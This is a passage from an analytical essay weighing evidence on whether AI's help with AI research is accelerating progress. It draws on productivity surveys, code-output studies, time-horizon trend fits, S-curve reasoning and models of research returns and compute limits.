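The twofold gain is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the loop's average strength since early 2025. It is a weaker guide to the future because it assumes that each new ECI point helps no more than the average point so far. Naam also asks whether fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress, but that can't be determined from a measurement made while people still do much of the work.

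For full automation, the same estimates of the value of better models are more favourable to Chan and colleagues. They imply that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as having two to four times as many AI researchers, which puts Chan and colleagues' "questionable" assumption of a doubling at the bottom of the range. With r at 1, the product of the elasticities would be between about 1 and 2 if research needed only AI labour, but between 0.3 and 0.65 if experiments accounted for two-thirds of research effort. So even complete automation might not sustain an acceleration, and how much research depends on compute for experiments matters at least as much as how skilled the AI is.

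The remaining premise is that full automation is close. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They extrapolate the recent growth of METR's time horizon to suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that delegating tasks is several steps short of automating the research process. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

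Measurements of real work also suggest that the time horizon gives too early a date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the milestone by about 15 months at the recent pace of three months per doubling that Chan and colleagues extrapolate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. If that continues, the delay would keep growing.

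AI's past progress in mathematics gives some reason to expect a sudden change instead. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) relays an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, in 2026. Patel expects AI research to go the same way because there, too, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The comparison holds best for work such as speeding up code. It holds less well for new training methods, because showing that one works at frontier scale can take far more computing power than checking a proof.

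Smith also summarises Naam's other arguments, including that AI research faces diminishing returns and needs exponentially more resources. r already includes these effects, so counting them against an estimate of r above 1 would count them twice. The same is true of the finding that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which Smith says is suggested by a model from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas.

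In September, Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. That argument has since weakened, because METR found in its November assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### The weaker of two returns

With a single value of r, more AI researchers and better AI researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli's model from October 2026 separates them into efficiency returns and capability returns. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, efficiency returns are the number of times the AI labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles. Both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, and the lower one determines how progress behaves in the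 long run.

Neither making AI cheaper nor extending it to new tasks can make up for the lack of the other. If AI gets cheaper but can't take on new tasks, a laboratory can use much more AI labour, but its research is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more work.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns and 1.07 for efficiency returns. The efficiency figure is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, both continuously compounded. It means that each doubling of cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed for progress to keep accelerating. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that vary all the inputs, and the efficiency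 returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

A small change in how effort is measured reverses the central result. Tadepalli counts only staff, as Ho and Whitfill did. If effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and progress on fixed chips would fade. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not suit a laboratory that has automated everything. Full automation would remove the limit set by human labour, but AI labour would still have to grow faster than ideas became harder to find.

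The estimates of efficiency growth behind the 0.92 differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest, 1.17 a year, comes from the falling price of running openly available AI models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It is the closest to the quantity being modelled, but it covers few AI models and only April 2024 to November 2025. The lowest, 0.09, counts only the training improvements that work at any scale. With staff growth unchanged, efficiency returns would be about 1.4 on the highest estimate and 0.1 on the lowest. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

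## Why more code and faster staff do not measure progress

Estimates of how much AI now contributes to its own improvement rely on a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Companies also publish figures on how much code their staff produce and how much of the work AI does. All of these figures measure activity. Extra code speeds up progress only if it leads to finished tasks, the tasks lead to more experiments, the experiments produce useful findings, and the findings improve the next model. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

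### From lines of code to better models

The best measurements of the early steps come from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

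| Output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks by a factor of about six between lines of code and commits, and by a further factor of about two between commits and releases. Lines of code are therefore a poor guide even to the number of separate changes a developer makes. Demirer and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to the fact that people still have to review and combine the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

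An AI laboratory can benefit from its code without releasing an app, so the factor of 1.3 may not apply to AI research. The losses in the early steps probably do apply, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job and some of what it writes isn't good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automated tests on a standard coding benchmark.

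A finished task may also contribute little to research. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI for work they would never have done by hand, such as drawing diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other or redoing a whole statistical analysis to check one number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a larger example. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would not have spent that time on them.

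Experiments often fail to produce findings. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together these made training about 11 per cent faster. Published science shows a similar gap between volume and results. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of AI papers had grown quickly, but the papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

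Finally, a finding may not improve a frontier model. In another experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents investigated how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

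### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic has published more of these figures than most companies. "When AI builds itself" reports the figures on code and staff productivity, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of research led by Claude.

| Figure | What it counts | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code per person, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per day, divided by the number of people who had contributed code in the past year | Automatic count |
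| Over 80 per cent of code written by Claude, May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude | Automatic attribution |
| 26 per cent of AI research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | Work that Claude mostly does from high-level instructions while people supervise | A Claude model |
| Staff 4 times as productive, March 2026 | Median estimate of output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 130 research staff, about themselves |

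The second and third figures are shares, so they don't measure speed. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code and people write as much as they used to, total output is five times what it was. If Claude has only taken over typing that people used to do, total output may not have changed.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none reached the top level, at which AI needs no human involvement. Even if Claude's ratings are somewhat generous, its share of the work has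 risen a lot since early 2026. However, the work could have shifted to Claude without getting much faster.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa estimated what it implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. The assumption about how the two combine makes little difference. If they were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, staff would spend less time coding as it got faster. Coding would then have to become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the time saved would still make researchers about 2.75 times as productive.

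The calculation is more sensitive to the value of the extra lines. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa finds that correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with critical code, lowers the estimate to about 2. His own central estimate is 2.5.

Laboratories also need chips for research, so making staff 2.5 times as productive doesn't make progress 2.5 times as fast. Forecasters disagree widely about how much higher productivity speeds up progress. Kwa thinks researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for research and development to go twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply around 8. Anthropic said that doubling progress through productivity would take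 roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40 if the observed gain was fourfold. Staff who were really four times as productive would slightly more than double the pace by Kwa's estimate, but would fall far short of doubling it by Anthropic's.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

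### Felt and measured speed

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

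If the Anthropic staff overestimated their speed in the same proportion, their actual gain would be a little under threefold, not fourfold. But there is no strong reason to expect that they did. Kwa thinks part of the error came from inexperience with AI tools, which hardly applies to people who build them.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part before, AI now reduced the time per task by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Among new recruits the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase, so neither result clearly differs from zero.

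METR believes the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The 2025 result is good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but it is an outdated estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed.

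In May 2026 METR criticised a different Anthropic survey from the one that produced the fourfold figure. Anthropic had used it in its February risk report to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. A survey this weak can't establish whether AI has sped research up a great deal.

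Epoch AI avoided self-reports in a July 2026 analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors had merged, and took the median. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the days on which someone contributed yielded work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier the share was 2 per cent, but that was only about two days out of 101. The last two quarters of 2025, at about 1 per cent each, make a better baseline.

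The rise is too large to be chance, and it suggests that some engineers now produce on some days what nobody could produce by hand. But on 75% of days in the latest quarter, the estimate was still under 12 hours. The AI judges ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built other things.

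### Picking the low apples

AI agents do sometimes find improvements to AI on their own, and for a while they can find them much faster than people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this might produce a burst instead of a lasting acceleration. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. An agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

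λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Jones's equation.) The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed monthly budget that it can spend on people or agents. People find improvements at a rate of 10 per cent of the remaining total per month. For the same money, agents search ten times as fast but can find only half of all the improvements. The laboratory uses whichever option currently finds more for the money. The table measures progress by the number of months people alone would have needed to get as far.

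| Months since the agent arrived | Pace compared with people alone | Progress so far, in months of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 5.7 |
| 2.2 (switch back to people) | Same | 5.9 |
| 12 | Same | 15.7 |

In the first month the laboratory makes nearly four months' worth of progress. A forecaster who extended that pace over a year would expect 46 months' worth, three times what the laboratory makes. If the laboratory kept using agents and never went back to people, its progress would never exceed 6.9 months' worth, however much it spent. The laboratory keeps its 3.7-month lead, as it would after a one-off jump in effort in Jones's model. But here the burst ends because the agent runs out of suitable problems, even though plenty of improvements remain.

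Under this model, it is also misleading to count AI agents as extra researchers. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent in March 2026 could add between about a week and about a month of professional work to well-optimised code. Running the same agent again wouldn't add a second week, because the first run has already found most of the improvements it can find.

Results so far from the public competition to train NanoGPT, the small language model from METR's experiment, are consistent with the view that more code does not necessarily mean more progress. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the agents' contributions each cut it by about 1 per cent, one by replacing slow code with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip.

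A better agent can find improvements that earlier agents could not, which starts another burst of progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of these gains depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the comparison suggests that the range of improvements AI agents can find is growing quickly.

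Because new models come out every few months, a series of bursts could look like smooth, fast progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect this in practice, partly because human discoveries also open up new work for agents. The acceleration would sustain itself if each generation of agents found improvements that extended the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the present agents' reach, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out AI's help to human researchers and the cost of experiments, so they offer it as a way of thinking about the problem and don't use it to predict dates.

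### Whether discoveries have sped up

Another check is to count discoveries rather than activity. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) searched public records from three fields for a change of pace around the start of 2026.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The data-transfer tool cURL went from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total. Growth was weaker among the more serious flaws, and weaker still among flaws that attackers are known to have used. In the first half of 2026, newly listed exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10 per cent on the previous six months, compared with 45 per cent for all vulnerabilities. Attackers may need more time, but the gap is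 a reason not to treat every reported flaw as equally valuable.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers per month nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, which shows more activity but not necessarily more important results. So METR also checked well-known lists of open problems. Since the start of the year, AI had helped to solve one problem from Stephen Smale's list and one and a half from Ben Green's. METR considered this weak evidence because few problems on such lists are solved in any year.

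METR collected seven series on progress in algorithms, the field closest to AI research, and none showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13 per cent faster in one recent annual release and 0.6 per cent faster in the latest. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

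METR found this puzzling, given the many reports of AI optimising code, and suggested several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to find better algorithms. AI may be worse at finding algorithms, or the data may be too poor to show a change. The discoveries may also be happening inside AI companies, which have good reason to keep them secret. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both announced efficiency gains that their own models found. Anthropic has deliberately made one of its public models less useful for frontier AI development, which would hold back outsiders but not its own staff. Flat public records are therefore evidence against a general speed-up in algorithmic progress, but much weaker evidence against one at the few laboratories where forecasters most expect it.

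### When activity understates progress

Activity measures can also understate progress. If AI helps a laboratory choose better experiments, so that two in ten lead to an improvement instead of one in ten, the laboratory finds improvements twice as fast while writing the same amount of code and running the same number of experiments. It might even write less code if it used the better choices to run fewer experiments.

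The main evidence that AI can make good research decisions comes from a comparison by Anthropic. At 129 moments picked because a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude therefore looks useful for catching mistakes, but researchers would need to know when to follow its suggestions. The Claude model that judged the suggestions could also see how each session had turned out, which researchers can't know when they make the decision.

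Kwa's estimate leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate for researchers would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. METR's second trial probably missed some of the developers who gain the most. Gains may also appear late, because a new training method can't raise a laboratory's scores until the laboratory has trained a model with it. For these reasons, a laboratory's progress could speed up by more than we would estimate from its code or staff surveys, and the scores of its successive models would be the first place to look for the speedup.

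## What a short run of fast progress can and cannot show

A laboratory releases only a few leading models a year, so there are only a handful of scores in which to look for a speed-up. Those scores can show that models have recently improved faster than before, but they are much weaker evidence about how long the faster pace will last, because several kinds of growth look almost the same at the start.

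### Exponentials and S-curves

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every month. An S-curve starts in the same way and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. On the most common S-curve, the logistic,

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − share of the ceiling already reached)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is therefore still 90 per cent of its initial value. It falls to 50 per cent only at half the ceiling, when less than one doubling remains. The table shows three hypothetical time horizons, in hours, that all initially double about every four months.

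| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

After a year the three paths differ by at most 7 per cent, and nobody can measure AI that precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval proportionally as wide around 64 hours would run from about 28 to 350 hours, so even after two years a single measurement might not rule out any of the three paths.

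METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). It also sees no sign of the growth slowing. The lack of a slowdown is a sensible basis for forecasting the next year, but it is evidence only against a ceiling close to the present level, because growth toward a ceiling a hundred times higher would not have visibly slowed yet.

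The unit of measurement can make progress appear to speed up or slow down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would seem to advance quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then slow down.

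Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025. If time horizons doubled every four months, the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. Before then, this quirk may have made progress look faster than it was. It should have made progress in 2025 look slower, but time horizons grew even faster that year.

### Where the trend line starts

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated how quickly the time horizon doubles, using a revised set of tasks. The first three rows below come from that update, and the last two come from *METR Time Horizons*, an independent essay about the update.

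| Models included | Doubling time | Growth if the trend lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 onwards, old tasks | 165 days | 21 times |
| 2023 onwards, revised tasks | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 64 times |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 256 times |

All five are reasonable readings of one kind of measurement, yet the fastest implies 20 times as much growth as the slowest. Changing only the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by more than a month. The estimate for 2025 also changed over time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. By January 2026, the estimate for 2025 was about three months.

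Starting a trend line at a late date gives more weight to current methods but leaves fewer data points, and a forecaster who starts it where progress seemed to speed up has selected a fast period. An early start date gives more weight to older methods, which is a problem if methods have since changed. No start date is neutral, so a forecast that depends on one should include the results for others.

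A one-off jump makes a short run of progress harder to extrapolate, because a trend line that starts just before the jump includes it in the normal pace. For the 2026 scores from Anthropic, METR fitted a line about 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) allowed for a jump when the Mythos models arrived and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor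 of 2.3 either way. If every human time is too short by the same factor, correcting the error shifts the whole line upwards on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope would change if the people METR recruited for the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Fast growth from a low base

A laboratory that rapidly scales up a new training method can soon reach the limit of its computing power. If the method starts with 1 per cent of the laboratory's computing power and that amount grows tenfold each year, it will use 10 per cent of the current total after one year and all of it after two. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the total. In practice the slowdown would come sooner, because the laboratory also needs computing power for other work. If the method can use at most half the total, it will reach that limit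 in about 20 months.

If the budget triples every year, the method's share grows only 3.3-fold a year and takes almost four years to rise from 1 per cent to 100. The eventual slowdown is also milder. Once the share reaches 100 per cent, growth in the input falls from tenfold a year to threefold. If each tenfold increase in the input brings the same gain in capability, new gains from the method then arrive a little under half as fast as before, and the laboratory keeps those it has already made.

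Many people think reinforcement learning has followed this pattern since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Laboratories used it to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. "METR Time Horizons" argues that capabilities grew faster because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning quickly, and that they probably couldn't keep that up for much more than another year.

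The timing fits this account better than the idea that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Time horizons and ECI scores started rising faster in 2024, but even in late 2025 Lifland estimated that AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast.

A rapid increase in an input doesn't guarantee an equally rapid increase in results. Before 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, given how much companies were expected to scale up reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt judged that progress had been about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

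In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR accepts that reinforcement learning sped up progress on the kind of tasks METR measures, but he suspects that other factors explain more of the bend in the trend. Test designers and AI companies both favour tasks that a computer can check automatically, so the tests increasingly resemble the training. The measured gains are then real but cover a narrowing range of work. Some of METR's harder tasks also let an AI check its score repeatedly as it works, which may suit AI better than people. With only about 20 useful data points, the bend could also partly be luck.

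### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI examined the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to earlier AI models' results, checked how well the curve predicted later ones, then added another observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

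Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two lines fit these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This makes luck a less convincing explanation than it was for the time horizon alone, although the measures overlap in what they test.

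For any one of these measures, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal beyond six months, because progress continues at its new, faster pace with two straight lines but keeps speeding up with a hyperbola until the forecast breaks down. Epoch AI also constrained its smooth curves so that none could bend downwards. The study is good evidence of acceleration between 2023 and early 2026, but it wasn't designed to detect the start of an S-curve.

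WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. We would expect that pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but also if the tests had shifted towards what models are trained on, as Becker suspects. Separating the two explanations would take a long series of results on work that is hard to check.

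### The slowdown predicted for 2026

The best guess in "METR Time Horizons" was that growth would begin to slow in 2026, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' computing power, and that time horizons would be back to doubling every seven months in 2027. Even after that slowdown, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave models with horizons about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months throughout. The essay also allowed that AI might instead speed up research enough to make horizons grow even faster.

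Some evidence at the time supported a slowdown. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the 80 per cent time horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025. The next releases did not fit that pattern at the 50 per cent level. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a five-hour time horizon, and compares the slow and fast trends with later results.

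| Model | Months after Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 hours | 8.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.5 | 7.8 hours | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include both predictions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers the figure for Mythos Preview from its scores on other tests, because the longest task in METR's set takes people about 30 hours. Still, both estimates are above even the fast trend. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought it was much too low. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip observes that the newest point, though noisy, seemed to refute a recent argument that the growth wasn't exponential. An argument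 has little support if it rests on one noisy point or if one such point can overturn it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. So the slowdown predicted for 2026 had not appeared by late November on tasks that computers can check. Whether progress will fully return to its old pace in 2027, as predicted, remains open.

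The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one moment, so they show lower ability, but not necessarily slower improvement. Becker's starting assumption is that weak and strong abilities improve at similar rates.

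Naam found that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than benchmarks implied. This is a reason not to assume that fast progress on tests carries over to research at the same speed, although a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend any better than a few months of benchmark scores can.

The absence of the expected slowdown doesn't show that the low-base mechanism is wrong, either, because gains from reinforcement learning could have slowed while another source of progress made up for it. When Mythos Preview appeared to deliver six months of progress in two months, Todd listed four possible explanations, each with different implications for the next models.

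- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a slow period. Later models should return to the old trend.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training computation. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Later models should keep the gain but improve at the old rate.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting errors. Progress on such tasks should keep speeding up, though not necessarily elsewhere.
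- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. The acceleration should continue and perhaps strengthen.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. Todd preferred an estimate that staff were 1.6 times as productive to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey, and a 1.6-fold gain would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.2. That conclusion was reasonable given one model, but later models make the fourth explanation more likely than Todd thought. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research.

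### If computing power grows more slowly

Forecasters can also ask what has been driving a trend and whether it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for computing power. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation with experiment compute as the only research effort. Once efficiency growth has settled at its long-run rate,

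growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, and γ, λ and β stay constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. If compute growth then halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 months.

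To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences in computing power should explain most of the differences in time horizon. On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted both families well, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation within them, or 95 per cent after a correction for inefficient mixes of model size and training data. The points levelled off slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard evidence from two families as decisive, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

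They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, a 50 per cent time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress must happen after the slowdown.

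The model is a useful correction to forecasts that extend a trend without accounting for how it will be funded. It isn't evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, though, because it assumes that more research labour, human or AI, adds nothing to progress. When labour is included, slower growth in computing power causes the same delay only if labour growth slows too.

The acceleration of 2024 also fits poorly with the model, which assumes that time horizons and computing power have both grown at constant rates since 2019. If time horizons began to double twice as often while total computing power kept growing three- to fourfold a year, something else must have changed. One possibility is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a low base. If that was the cause, the old relationship between time horizons and computing power might return once reinforcement learning's share of computing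 power stopped rising.

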